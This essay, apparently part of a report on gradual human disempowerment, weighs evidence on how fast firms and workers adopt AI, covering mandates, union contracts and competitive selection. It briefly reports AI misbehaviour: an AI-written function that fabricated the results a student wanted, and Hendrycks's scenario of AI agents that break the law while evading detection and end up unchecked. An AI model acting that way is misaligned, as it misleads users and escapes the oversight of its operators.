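Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to transform economies over decades. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) provides much of the support for the argument from users. In their account, AI affects society only after a long series of steps. Developers improve a model and turn it into a product, people learn to use it, and organisations, and sometimes laws, change to make the most of it. Each step has its own speed limit, and a better model speeds up only the first. Narayanan told the publisher Tim O'Reilly in an interview that the pace of adoption depends on how quickly people can change their behaviour.

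Their main historical example is the electric motor, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Power stations in the United States began selling electricity in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. They did not supply half until about 1920.

In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Every machine had to stand where a belt could reach it, and the whole system turned even if only one person was working. Many of the first owners to buy electric motors replaced the steam engine with one but kept the shafts and belts, so they saved some fuel but gained little else.

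The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, switch off idle ones, and build lighter, single-floor factories, since the ceiling no longer had to carry the shafts. But that required a new building, and few owners wanted to pull down a sound old one. Engineers and managers also had to learn how to design such factories, so productivity did not rise sharply until the 1920s.

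A firm that has given its marketing staff a chatbot and changed nothing else is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor and left everything else as it was. The figures on depth of use fit this comparison well. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that the slow part is still to come, because a firm that reorganises around AI must settle who is liable for the AI's mistakes, retrain its staff and persuade its customers.

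### Faster than the personal computer

One objection is that generative AI has spread unusually quickly. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, the economists who ran the survey of workers that Allen used, compared generative AI with earlier technologies in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). Two years after ChatGPT appeared, nearly 40 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. The personal computer had reached about 20 per cent three years after the first IBM PC, and the internet about 20 per cent two years after it opened to commercial traffic.

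That is a big difference, but it comes mainly from use outside work. Bick, Blandin and Deming found that generative AI had spread at work about as fast as the personal computer. People have most of their implicit influence at work, so the workplace comparison is the relevant one for gradual disempowerment.

The comparison also overstates AI's uptake. In 1984 a family had to spend a large sum to use a computer at home, but anyone with a browser can try a chatbot for free. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call this confusing deployment with diffusion. They object to a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months. They argue that curious people will try anything with enough publicity, and note that ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at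 length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day.

Surveys of professionals can also lump together very different uses of AI. Most American doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 to 12 per cent between 2023 and 2024.

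Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant deployment has made some difference. People adopting the internet in the 1990s had several years to get used to the idea while prices fell, but people now have to decide about each new use of AI almost as soon as they hear of it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that not using AI has become "somewhat of an active choice". If true, this supports the argument from users, because more of today's non-users have at least had the chance to adopt AI. That support would be weaker if most of them adopt it the next time they decide.

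A second objection is that AI is improving much faster than motors did. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models have since reached up to 27 hours on a newer set of tasks.

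At that rate, the length of task that models could manage grew nearly eightfold between November 2025 and early October 2026. Over the same period, the share of American firms using AI grew by about two-fifths. Narayanan and Kapoor could take this as confirmation, since their theory predicts that capability will advance much faster than uptake. In the guide they say that they predict slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, and that a breakthrough tomorrow should not change anybody's mind about their theory.

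But if AI's capabilities grow faster than its use, firms will also have more to gain when they do adopt it. A factory owner who waited until 1925 got a somewhat better motor than one who bought in 1905, and still had to put up a new building. A firm that waits until 2030 to adopt AI will start with something better than the chatbots of 2023, possibly a system that can do whole jobs. In that case, it could go from no use to heavy use in a year or two, so its long wait would be a poor predictor of how fast its use grows once it starts.

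The comparison with the motor is also flawed because a motor could not design a factory, whereas AI agents may do part of the reorganising themselves. They can already use a firm's software, read its manuals and write programs to connect its systems. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many limits lie outside the AI, so a more capable system cannot remove them. Their example is air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks, because of regulation and disputes between organisations that a better computer would not resolve. They admit in a footnote, though, that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

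The limits on uptake are probably strong in air traffic control, hospitals and courts. They are weaker for a new firm, which has no established way of working to replace. Some evidence hints that such firms are already appearing. Allen cites research that found a jump in new AI-related businesses in 2023, and American firms with one to four employees now use AI slightly more than firms with five to 19. If these firms grow, an industry can change even if its older firms don't, though that depends on whether the older firms lose customers by refusing AI.

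oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of a simpler mistake. The fact that AI's effects arrive gradually, she argues, does not show that AI is continuous with past technologies, because effects may be gradual only at first. That seems fair. A slow beginning fits a slow technology, and it also fits a fast one that has barely started.

### What a slow start buys

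The time available depends on whether one measures how many firms use AI or how deeply they use it. The share of American firms using AI will reach three-quarters in late 2032 if it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, or in early 2031 if it follows the S-shaped curve that economists usually fit to new technologies. Both projections are crude, since they rest on less than a year of comparable data and adoption could level off at any point, but both imply that adoption will take years rather than decades. Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of decades applies to depth of use, for which nobody has a long or reliable data series.

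A brief fall in reported AI use can also be mistaken for a plateau. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the Census figures showing that AI use by the largest companies had slipped from about 14 to 12 per cent over the summer. By February 2026, after the Census broadened its question, about 30 per cent of those companies reported using AI, and by October about 40 per cent did. The change of wording explains much of the rise to 30 per cent, but not the later rise to 40 per cent.

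Gradual disempowerment could happen even if uptake stayed slow for decades. A plateau in uptake would be evidence that the process will stop partway, provided that firms could have gone further and would have gained from it. None of these series shows such a plateau yet, so for now they support only the claim that disempowerment will be slower.

Workers can also lose some of their influence before their employer adopts AI. Suppose the clerks at an insurance company ask for a pay rise and threaten to strike. Ten years ago, a strike would have stopped claims from being processed. The company still doesn't use AI, but its managers have seen a demonstration of a system that processes claims and could buy it within a month, so the clerks' threat is already weaker. A survey would correctly record the company as a non-adopter, even though its clerks have lost influence.

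The 1.75 million jobs that managers expect to cut might have a similar effect, since people bargain based on what they think will happen. But managers have often been too optimistic about new machinery, and the clerks may know better than they do that a system that works well in a demonstration may fail on real claims.

### One system, many decisions

Delegation is the hardest of these to measure, and it matters most. Suppose that only one of the 100 firms in the imaginary economy uses AI, a recruitment agency with ten staff that handles job applications for all the others. Its system rejects most applicants before anybody reads their letters, and two employees each spend five hours a week checking it.

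The adoption rate in this economy is 1 per cent, and staff use AI for 10 of the 60,000 hours worked each week. The other 99 firms can truthfully say that they don't use AI. Yet the system judges everyone who applies for a job in the economy, including the 58-year-old man who has never used a chatbot.

Pricing could work in much the same way. Suppose 20 landlords own half the flats in a city and subscribe to the same pricing program. Every Monday, one employee at each company spends ten minutes reviewing the rents it recommends and accepts nearly all of them. In practice the program sets the rents, although the employees would probably say that AI helps them do it. Landlords who don't subscribe follow their neighbours' prices, so rents across the city depend on a program with 20 regular users.

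Delegating more work to AI can make its use look shallower. An accountant who works with a chatbot for ten hours a week is a heavy user. If an agent later takes over the same accounts and she only checks the results on Fridays, her use falls to an hour a week. A survey that measures hours would count this as a decline in AI use.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* provides the nearest thing to evidence on delegation. It reports that 66 per cent of firms using AI used it solely to augment their workers' tasks, so even in the winter of 2025–26 a third used it for something more. The 66 per cent may be too high, because firms decide for themselves what counts as augmenting, and the landlord's employee would fall into that group. But most firms that use AI in three functions to write text and look things up have probably not delegated much.

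Low average uptake of AI is less reassuring because uptake is uneven. AI is most common in large firms and in the finance and information sectors, where a single decision or product can affect many people. A small shop that writes advertisements with a chatbot mostly affects itself. Low use in retail and construction will not make up for extensive delegation to AI in lending.

To measure how much people have delegated, a statistician would have to start with decisions rather than users. Of the loans that banks refused last month, the rents that landlords raised and the job applications that employers rejected, the statistician would count those in which a person considered the case and had the time and authority to decide it differently.

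## Choice and compulsion at work

A family that dislikes a new gadget can stop using it. At work, managers usually choose the tools, staff use them, and customers live with the results. A loan officer, for example, probably had no say in choosing her bank's AI system, and she can overrule it only if the bank gives her the time and authority. An employer can also count how often each person uses a tool and consider this when deciding on pay or redundancies. So the third premise of the argument from users, that households and workplaces delay, reshape or refuse new technology, might be true of households and false of workplaces.

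Staff do keep some freedom, because a manager who orders them to use a tool cannot see everything they do with it.

### What staff make of a tool

Orlikowski (2000), in *Using Technology and Constituting Structures*, argued that software's effect on an organisation depends on what staff repeatedly do with it. Orlikowski calls this pattern of use a technology-in-practice, to distinguish it from the program that the maker ships. In an earlier version of the argument, *Technologies-in-Practice*, Orlikowski (1999) borrowed the anthropologist Jean Lave's comparison with a supermarket, where all shoppers enter the same building but some of the aisles might as well not exist for any one shopper.

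The main example is Notes, a program for email and shared databases that went on sale in 1989. A large consulting firm, which Orlikowski calls Alpha, bought thousands of copies so that its consultants could share what they learned instead of solving the same problem twice. Many consultants never unwrapped the manual. Orlikowski followed half a dozen managers and partners for a few days after their training, and they used Notes for an average of two minutes a day, usually to check for email.

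They had good reasons. Alpha expected them to bill nearly all their hours to clients, and they could not bill time spent learning Notes. Alpha's promotion system was also "up or out", and knowing something that colleagues did not was an advantage, so sharing it in a database looked like a mistake.

At a software company that Orlikowski calls Zeta, 50 customer support specialists used Notes to record every call and how they had solved the problem. The database grew from about 4,000 entries in December 1992 to 35,000 two years later, by which time staff said a search could solve up to half of new problems. The specialists also used it in ways nobody had planned. Managers wanted them to type in the details during each call, but many wrote on paper first and typed afterwards. They read through colleagues' unsolved cases and offered help without being asked.

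These cases count against the idea that a technology dictates how people work. But Alpha's consultants ignored the executive who bought Notes because the firm's rules on billing and promotion put them at a disadvantage if they did what he wanted. Zeta's managers, by contrast, rewarded teamwork and assessed staff partly on their use of Notes. If Alpha had done the same, most of its consultants would presumably have opened the program. Staff at both firms chose whether and how to use Notes, but their employers set the incentives that shaped those choices.

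Zeta's specialists also wrote down how they handled each case. In the 1990s these records helped new recruits learn. A company with such records today could use them to train an AI system to answer the calls. Alpha's consultants kept their knowledge to themselves for selfish reasons, but this meant the firm still needed them.

### Five responses to AI

Imagine an insurance company that gives its staff an AI assistant for drafting letters to customers. Staff could respond in at least five ways:

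- Use as intended: a clerk drafts her letters with the assistant.
- Reshaping: a clerk writes his own letters and uses the assistant only to look for mistakes.
- Hidden use: a trainee uses AI for the reports she is supposed to write herself, and tells nobody.
- Token use: a manager asks the assistant a few pointless questions a day so that the records show him using it.
- Refusal: a clerk never opens it.

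The company's records might show the manager with the pointless questions as its keenest user.

People commonly use AI tools as intended where the tools suit their work. In *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering*, Giray, Demirörs and colleagues (2025) surveyed 204 software practitioners in 38 countries between May and November 2025. Four in five used generative AI regularly, mostly for writing code. The rest mainly lacked the skill or time, saw no need for it, or thought the tools were not good enough yet. Employers more often provided access than training or clear policies, so many staff had to work out for themselves what the tools were for.

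Refusal is harder to measure, because staff have reason to conceal it. *The One AI Holdout* (2026), an article by the consultancy Korn Ferry, cites a survey in which 29 per cent of employees, and 44 per cent of the youngest generation of workers, admitted to pushing back. Pushing back could mean anything from complaining in a meeting to sabotage, though Korn Ferry suspects that some of it is sabotage.

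Some staff resist while appearing to obey. Huxiu's *AI使用纳入绩效考核* (2026), a Chinese article about companies that grade staff on their use of AI, describes employees who use it as ordered but leave its mistakes uncorrected. One feared that the company would dismiss anyone whose job the AI had really learned. These employees exercise a little implicit influence by withholding judgement that their employer needs. This works only while the AI makes mistakes that nobody else will catch, and those mistakes may harm customers.

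### Quotas and rankings

Many employers no longer let staff decide how much to use AI. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* report that some require people to spend a set amount of time on AI platforms or to use a set number of tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies count to measure use. Stoller's *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity company Mimecast grades employees on AI in their reviews but gives no credit for time saved.

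Huxiu describes stricter rules in China. An internet company in Shenzhen requires its programmers to generate more than 80 per cent of their code with AI, and gives those who fall short a worse quarterly review. Programmers there post screenshots to complain that the counting system has mistaken their AI code for their own work. Another company told its designers to make over 40 per cent of their pictures with AI. This doubled their workload, because they had to generate dozens to get one they could use.

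Rules like these encourage people to use AI for show. At Meta, programmers used tokens unnecessarily to move up a ranking of employees by token consumption, and the ranking came down after two days. Hale (2026), in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, reports that employees exaggerate how much AI has helped them, even when it slows them down. This may be one reason why managers and staff disagree about how well AI adoption is going. Huxiu cites a 2025 survey of 1,600 people in which 75 per cent of company leaders thought their adoption of AI had succeeded, compared with 45 per cent of employees.

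The best measurement of perfunctory AI use comes from a large medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to each ask its AI assistant at least 200 questions a month. Gong, Hou and colleagues (*When Less Is More*, 2026) found that many more people tried the assistant after the rule came in. But the number of questions per person clustered at the target, and 31 per cent of all questions were repeats or unrelated to work.

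The company then lowered the target to 100. Its branches did this at different times, so Gong and colleagues could compare branches that had switched with those that had not. The lower target cut the number of questions by 30 per cent, and about nine-tenths of the fall was in repeated or off-task questions. The number of genuine work questions hardly changed. Sales staff's monthly sales rose by 7 per cent, perhaps because they had stopped wasting time on the quota.

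At this company, nearly a third of the recorded use was padding, so figures for depth of use may be too high wherever employers set quotas. This supports the argument that users limit disempowerment, because less work runs through AI than the records show. But most of the questions were about work, and employees kept asking them after the company halved the target.

Compulsion can also change people's minds. Sales staff at a large online education company in China made little use of an AI tool that suggested teachers for prospective students' trial lessons, according to Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI*. The company temporarily made the tool compulsory so that researchers could evaluate it fairly. Staff kept using it afterwards, which one of the researchers told CUHK Business School the team had not expected. Unlike the medical-device company,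 which counted questions, the education company made staff use AI for a decision that was already part of their job, and that probably gave them a better idea of what it was good for. Their continued use also suggests that many refusals come from unfamiliarity and would end after a period of compulsory use.

Some employers have cut back on AI or reconsidered pushing staff to use it, mainly because of rising costs (Dobson, 2026, *Employers cut back on AI as costs soar*; The Irish Times, 2026, *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more*). These cuts limit the use of AI, but probably only until prices fall.

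### Thirty-six graduate workers

People can also feel compelled to use AI when nobody has ordered them to. For *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) held hour-long interviews between May and September 2025 with 36 graduate students who both studied and did research at an American research university. English was a foreign language for 15 of them. All but one of the 36 used AI, mostly for writing, summarising and quick questions.

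Thirty-five of the 36 described AI making up facts or sources, 28 worried about relying on it too much, and 25 said they had come to trust it less. One student got chatbot advice to sterilise live frogs with ethanol, which would have killed them.

Standard theories of adoption assume that people keep using a tool because they find it useful and satisfying. Viana and colleagues wanted to explain why people keep using one they distrust. They describe a cycle with three stages:

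1. Risk: a failure, such as a made-up reference, makes the user aware of a danger.
2. Mitigation: the user does something about it, such as checking answers elsewhere or keeping AI away from certain tasks.
3. Justification: some danger remains, and the user finds a reason to put up with it.

The next failure starts the cycle again.

One doctoral student had ChatGPT write all the code for a statistics project, and eventually could not remember how to set up a basic data table. The student then spent two hours trying to get ChatGPT to do a complicated task without understanding it well enough to describe it, and afterwards learned to do it in half an hour from manuals and videos. Soon after that, a graph stayed the same whatever data went into it, because ChatGPT had written a function that made up the results the student hoped to see. The student went back to programming forums and Google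 Scholar, kept ChatGPT as a last resort, and decided it was acceptable for jobs that did not need to be completely accurate. New laboratory rules against using AI to write or to enter data made this easier to stick to.

The students did this in three areas at once, dealing with errors in AI output, worries about their own skills and conscience, and what other people might think. All but one set limits on what they would use AI for, and 22 gave it up for particular tasks, both clear cases of reshaping. One stopped asking it for research papers because sorting the real ones from the fakes took as long as finding them.

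Fifteen students also hid their use of AI from some people while telling others. One was ashamed of needing help with a concluding paragraph. Another talked about it freely in bars but not in the laboratory, where nobody had discussed what was allowed. Sixteen students said their institution had no policy, which made silence the safest choice.

Their most common justification, given by 33, was that they used AI only for dull or low-stakes work. Another 29 mentioned the time it saved, 17 the demands of the university or the job market, and 15 that everybody else was using it. Nine of the 15 non-native English speakers said that AI made up for a disadvantage they had not chosen. A student from Burma described in a paper exactly how ChatGPT had helped with the English, then defended using it to a sceptical committee. One professor who would not accept this lost their place on the examining board.

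Viana and colleagues conclude that these students were complying rather than expressing a preference. On this reading, outside pressure keeps people using AI, along with a lot of unseen work in checking it, hiding it and coming to terms with it. They ask why anyone would need such elaborate defences for a tool whose benefits clearly outweighed its drawbacks.

That question is weaker evidence than the interviews behind it, because people also make excuses for things they enjoy, such as flying abroad on holiday. More students mentioned saving time than mentioned outside demands, and students under real compulsion could not have dropped AI for whole categories of work. "Pressure" seems a fairer word than "compliance" for most of them. The exception is a student who had a rule against brainstorming with AI and broke it when stressed, depressed and unable to take a break from work.

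The sample has limits too. The students all came from one university. They also volunteered, so those with strong feelings were probably more likely to come forward. Universities treat written work as evidence of ability, which gives students a reason to hide their use of AI that a warehouse worker would not have. The interviews also ended more than a year ago, and AI has improved a great deal since.

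Still, an adoption survey would count 35 of these 36 students as users, though 25 trusted AI less than before and most checked its output. Their checking supports the argument that users limit disempowerment, because it keeps human judgement in the work. But they checked because AI made mistakes, and they will have less reason to as it makes fewer.

### Projects that organisations abandon

Organisations also sometimes decide against building an AI system, or stop building or using one. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) reviewed about 160 sources, including research papers, journalism and industry reports, and sorted the reasons into six groups: ethical concerns, objections from the people involved, technical difficulties during development, problems within the organisation (such as changing priorities), shortages of money or expertise, and legal concerns.

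They then examined a public database of AI incidents, which had 2,109 entries in October 2025, and found 91 that involved an abandoned system. Ethical concerns such as discrimination or surveillance played a part in 81 of the 91. Outside objections, including social media anger, criticism from advocacy groups and press investigations, played a part in about half, and legal concerns in about four in ten. In 85 per cent of cases the organisation dropped the system only after putting it into use.

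In a survey, 28 people who build or manage AI systems described 12 projects that their organisations had abandoned and five that they thought should have been abandoned but went ahead. Technical problems featured in 14 of these 17 cases, organisational problems in nine, shortages of money or expertise in nine, ethical concerns in three, and legal concerns in one.

Chappidi and Singh expected some of this difference, because people report scandals to an incident database but not chatbots that never worked. The survey is also very small. But both sets of cases are consistent with organisations dropping AI when it fails or costs too much, and dropping it for ethical reasons mostly when outsiders have noticed the problem.

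Staff objections play little part in this account. In one of the five projects that went ahead, a practitioner warned a client that a system for extracting details from leases would invent some of them, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first". Most respondents said their organisation had no set process for deciding whether to build an AI system, so there was no obvious moment at which anyone could have objected.

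Organisations may also return to projects they abandoned. Several respondents expected their organisation to try again once it had more time or staff, and others said buying a system from someone else had proved cheaper or easier. HireVue, which sells hiring software, removed facial analysis from its product after criticism but kept screening applicants by algorithm. Of the reasons for dropping AI, technical failure and high cost are the most likely to disappear as AI improves, so abandoned projects are better evidence that delegation will be slow than that it will stop.

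### What Hollywood's writers won

A union can bargain over AI before employers have settled how to use it. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents film and television writers in the United States, did so during a 2023 strike that halted much of the industry for months. Michigan Public (2023) reported that members approved the resulting contract with 99 per cent of the vote. Under the contract, a studio has to tell writers if it gives them material that AI produced, and it cannot require a writer to use AI.

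That contract expired on 1 May 2026. Its successor runs until 1 May 2030 and keeps all the 2023 protections, according to a WGA summary. The new contract also requires companies to notify the union in writing if they license writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment for the writers, but it has no veto and no guaranteed share.

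The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* described the summary as rather light on AI. The union's priority was health insurance, for which it won at least $321 million in extra contributions, and members approved the contract by 4,282 votes to 456, the WGA (2026) announced. The health fund was short of money partly because the industry had shrunk and fewer writers had jobs.

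The agreement gives writers a right that few employees have. A programmer in Shenzhen with an 80 per cent quota, for example, cannot choose to write the code himself. But the agreement cannot make a studio commission more scripts. A clause that does not mention AI may protect writers' influence just as well. The new contract extends to more television series a rule that the studio must employ two writers during production in addition to the head writer, and this rule applies regardless of what AI can do.

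### When staff can limit delegation

Staff can keep an employer from delegating a decision to AI when the employer cannot make the decision without them, which is sometimes the case when their skills are scarce. A small hospital with one specialist in brain scans has to listen if she says a system is unsafe, whereas an insurer with 300 claims clerks can ignore any one of them. The professor who left the examining board was surely an expert, but the department had other professors.

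This power is the least secure, because AI may supply the skill that was scarce. A system could learn from the specialist's own reports, like the 35,000 entries at Zeta. She may also lose some of her skill if she relies on the system, like the student who forgot how to set up a data table.

The law can make someone's agreement necessary even when many others have the same skill. If a structural engineer has to sign every set of drawings and is liable for a collapse, her firm cannot submit a design that she refuses to sign, and she has a strong reason to check what AI produces. But the law usually requires only a signature, which she can give without checking. If the firm gives her ten minutes to review a building that used to take her two days, AI makes the decisions and she is still liable for them. Liability limits delegation to AI only where the rules or the courts also require that the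 signer has enough time to review the work and disagree.

Employers may not think about liability until something goes wrong. Legal concerns came up in only one of the 17 cases in Chappidi and Singh's survey, but in about four in ten of the public cases, most of which involved systems already in use.

Collective agreements have an advantage over skill and liability because they still apply when an individual gives in. The student who broke a private rule against brainstorming with AI was alone and exhausted. An equally exhausted television writer would still have a contract that forbids the studio to require AI use, and colleagues who would object if it did. Even the modest laboratory rules helped one student, who no longer had to decide each time whether to use AI.

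But workers need bargaining power to get such an agreement, and AI can take it away. The writers won their agreement by stopping production when studios could not replace them. So a union's best chance to limit delegation comes early, while AI still does the work badly. At that point, though, members may see little reason to give up a pay rise for a clause about AI.

Workers with no scarce skill, legal role or union can still adapt AI to their own way of working or use it only for show. That can delay delegation to AI as long as their manager does not look closely or the tool is not good enough to replace them.

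Even a strong agreement binds only the companies that sign it. A producer who has not signed can use an AI-written script, pay no writers, and offer the film to the same audiences and streaming services.

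## Does competition between firms punish refusal?

If audiences like AI-written films as much as films written by people, producers who never signed with the writers' union will have more money for their next film than studios that did. After enough years, the union's contract might cover only a small part of what people watch, even if no studio changes its mind about AI.

This is the selection argument, and it is the main threat to the fourth premise of the argument from users, that people's choices survive pressure from rivals. It has four steps:

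1. Delegating work and decisions to AI lowers a firm's costs or improves its decisions.
2. Firms that delegate therefore grow faster than firms that refuse.
3. Firms that refuse either shrink or copy the others.
4. So in the long run it hardly matters what any one manager, worker or customer wanted.

Any of these steps could fail. Even if none does, the argument doesn't say whether the long run is five years or a hundred.

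### Survival of the profitable

Economists first used this reasoning in a dispute about whether firms maximise profits. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) doubted that managers know enough to do so, but thought economists could still predict which firms would last, because firms that make losses disappear. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Before long, everyone still moving is on that road, and an onlooker might think they had planned their route well.

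Alchian's version leaves a fair amount of room for refusing a technology. A firm needs some profit to survive, but not the most it could make. Its survival depends on how it compares with its actual rivals, as in a race that somebody wins "even if all the competitors loaf". If every translation agency in a country refuses AI, none of them loses customers by refusing. Once one agency starts using AI, the others may lose customers to that agency.

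Alchian also warned that survival can be due to luck, using an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins for eight hours a day, and each pair plays until the two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing, by luck alone. Similarly, a family workshop that has turned down every new machine since 1900 and is still open may just have been lucky, and workshops that turned the machines down and closed are rarely written about.

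In 1953, Milton Friedman made the bolder claim that economists could assume firms maximise profits, because competition would have removed any that did not. As *A Tale of Two Classics* retells it, such a firm is like an expert pool player, who plays as if calculating every angle but is really just well practised. If Friedman was right, no firm can keep to a principle that reduces its profits for long.

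In a 1964 critique of Friedman (discussed in Hodgson 1994, *Optimisation and Evolution*), Sidney Winter tried to work out when selection would favour firms that maximise profits. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley 2007) reviews the work that followed. In the model that Winter built with Richard Nelson, firms reinvest their profits, so the most profitable kind of firm grows fastest and ends up with the whole market. But the model holds prices fixed and gives every firm the same technology. Nelson and Winter saw that the most profitable way to run a firm might change as the market changed. Blume and Easley later showed that once prices can move, inefficient firms sometimes drive out efficient ones.

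Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner found another gap. An owner who maximises expected profit takes spare cash out of the firm, and a run of unlucky years can then bankrupt it. More cautious firms last longer, so a refuser with money in the bank might outlive a rival that borrowed heavily to install AI, even if AI was the better bet on average.

### Selection among AI systems

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks applied the argument to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He tells a story, which he labels as speculative, about a company whose AI writes advertisements from detailed instructions. After a good year, the managers find it quicker to ask for a new campaign based on what worked before. Later they give the AI a bank account and the power to hire and fire. People check its work carefully at first but stop after months without a mistake. Companies that resist will "simply be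 outcompeted", and those with weaker AI will copy the designs of those with better AI.

Hendrycks describes two kinds of selection. Customers and investors choose between firms, while firms choose between AI agents and keep whichever performs best. An agent that must never break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught breaking it, so Hendrycks expects the second to do better on the whole, and firms to make more copies of it.

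A firm takes years to fail, but it can replace an AI sales agent in an afternoon. So while an industry was still full of refusers, the AI systems at its other firms could already be changing fast, without any influence from the refusers and in directions their owners had not chosen and might not notice.

However, as Hendrycks acknowledges, an agent that breaks the law benefits its owner only if the fines are smaller than the profits. Bigger fines or more frequent inspections could therefore reverse its advantage. Surveys can also test the prediction that firms will stop checking. In DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a British government study based on interviews with 3,500 businesses in early 2025, 67 per cent of the firms using AI reported significant human input or checking, and only 2 per cent reported none. Managers probably overstate how carefully they check, and most of these firms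 were using AI to write text. The figures also cover only an early stage of adoption, so they can't show whether firms will check less later.

### How long would it take?

A simple model gives the selection argument some dates. Let x be the share of an industry's sales that belongs to adopters, and let s be the difference between the yearly growth rates of adopters and refusers. The adopters' share then grows at the rate

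s · x · (1 − x)

If adopters' sales grow faster than refusers' sales by s, the ratio of adopters' sales to refusers' sales grows at the rate s. That ratio is 1 to 4 when adopters have 20 per cent of the market and 4 to 1 when they have 80 per cent, so it must grow sixteenfold for adopters to get from 20 to 80 per cent. This takes about 55 years if s is 5 per cent a year and about 5.5 years if s is 50 per cent.

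The same argument therefore supports different conclusions depending on one number, and an example shows where that number comes from. Suppose two accountancy firms each charge clients £10 million a year, spend £9 million, and reinvest half of the £1 million profit in a business worth £5 million. Both grow by 10 per cent a year. One of them then adopts AI and cuts its costs by 4 per cent, which raises its profit to £1.36 million and its growth to 13.6 per cent. If an industry consisted of firms like these two, adopters would need about 77 years to go from 20 to 80 per cent of the industry.

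If AI cut costs by 40 per cent, profit would rise to £4.6 million, the adopter would grow by 46 per cent a year, and the same change would take less than eight years.

This assumes that nobody lowers prices, but price cuts are the main danger to a refuser. If the adopter's costs are 4 per cent lower, it can push the refuser into a loss only by charging less than £9 million for the same work. It would then earn less than £360,000, about a quarter of what it could have earned without the price cut, so it would probably not try. If its costs are 40 per cent lower, it could charge £8.5 million and still make £3.1 million, while the refuser would lose £500,000 a year by matching that price.

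Alchian's test of positive profits therefore implies, roughly, that a firm that refuses AI can survive as long as prices fall by less than its profit margin. The translator who refused AI faced rivals charging 70 per cent less, and no translation agency has a margin that large.

### What speeds it up and what slows it down

Adoption spreads faster when refusers copy adopters than when adopters only outgrow them. If some refusers switch each year after looking at their rivals, and more switch when there are more adopters, the formula keeps its shape but s gets bigger. Suppose adopters grow 5 per cent a year faster than refusers, and copying raises s from 5 to 50 per cent. Adopters' share then rises from 20 to 80 per cent in 5.5 years instead of 55. Most of that rise comes from refusers switching, so few firms have to go bankrupt.

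New firms also speed up the spread of AI. Suppose adopters and refusers grow equally fast, but each year firms with a tenth of the market close and new firms, all using AI, take their place. The adopters' share would rise from 20 to 80 per cent in about 14 years. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms do use AI more.

American retail in the 1990s is a precedent. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2006) found that virtually all of the decade's growth in retail productivity came from new, more productive shops replacing much less productive ones that closed. Large national chains opened many of the new shops, and most of the old shopkeepers retired or went out of business rather than learning to work like the chains.

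Lenders and shareholders can punish a firm for refusing AI before customers do. Blume and Easley note that a firm may fail because it cannot raise money, and that whether it can depends on what investors believe. If investors are convinced that AI is the future, a firm that refuses it may struggle to get a loan even if it is as profitable as its rivals, and a firm that adopts it may get money that it wastes.

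Selection is also slower because many people stay with their accountant out of habit or to avoid the nuisance of changing. If no more than one client in ten leaves each year, however cheap the rivals are, accountants who refuse to use AI will still have more than half of their clients after six years. That may be long enough for a 60-year-old owner to reach retirement, but not for a trainee.

A firm in a local market competes only with other firms in that market. Two dentists in a small town compete with each other, but neither loses patients to an AI-run clinic 200 miles away, however good it is. Translation firms don't have this protection, because a customer can send a document anywhere.

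Regulation helps firms that refuse AI when it raises adopters' costs. If the law required a qualified accountant to review every set of accounts, AI might save adopters 10 per cent instead of 40. In the example, adopters would then need about 31 years to go from 20 to 80 per cent.

### Firms that survive at half the productivity

Firms in the same industry differ widely in productivity, which they would not if competition removed weak firms quickly. Chad Syverson's review *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) reports that, within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity made on average almost twice as much as one at the 10th percentile from the same measured labour, machinery and materials. In China and India, it made more than five times as much.

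These productivity gaps also last. A plant that is well ahead of its industry this year will usually keep roughly 60 to 80 per cent of its lead next year. Part of the gap is mismeasurement, since a factory that sells better goods at higher prices looks more productive. More productive plants are also more likely to survive, but many poor performers stay in business.

For *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (2007), Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen's team interviewed managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany, and scored how well each firm tracked its work, set targets and rewarded staff. Firms with higher scores were more productive and more likely to survive, and the sample had a long tail of very badly run firms. Bloom and Van Reenen attributed about half of that tail to weak competition and to family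 firms that had passed control to the eldest son.

A firm can go decades without using well-known, profitable methods, particularly if it has few rivals or patient family owners. A firm that refuses AI gives up one method among many, so if it is otherwise well run, it could easily stay ahead of a badly run firm that has adopted AI.

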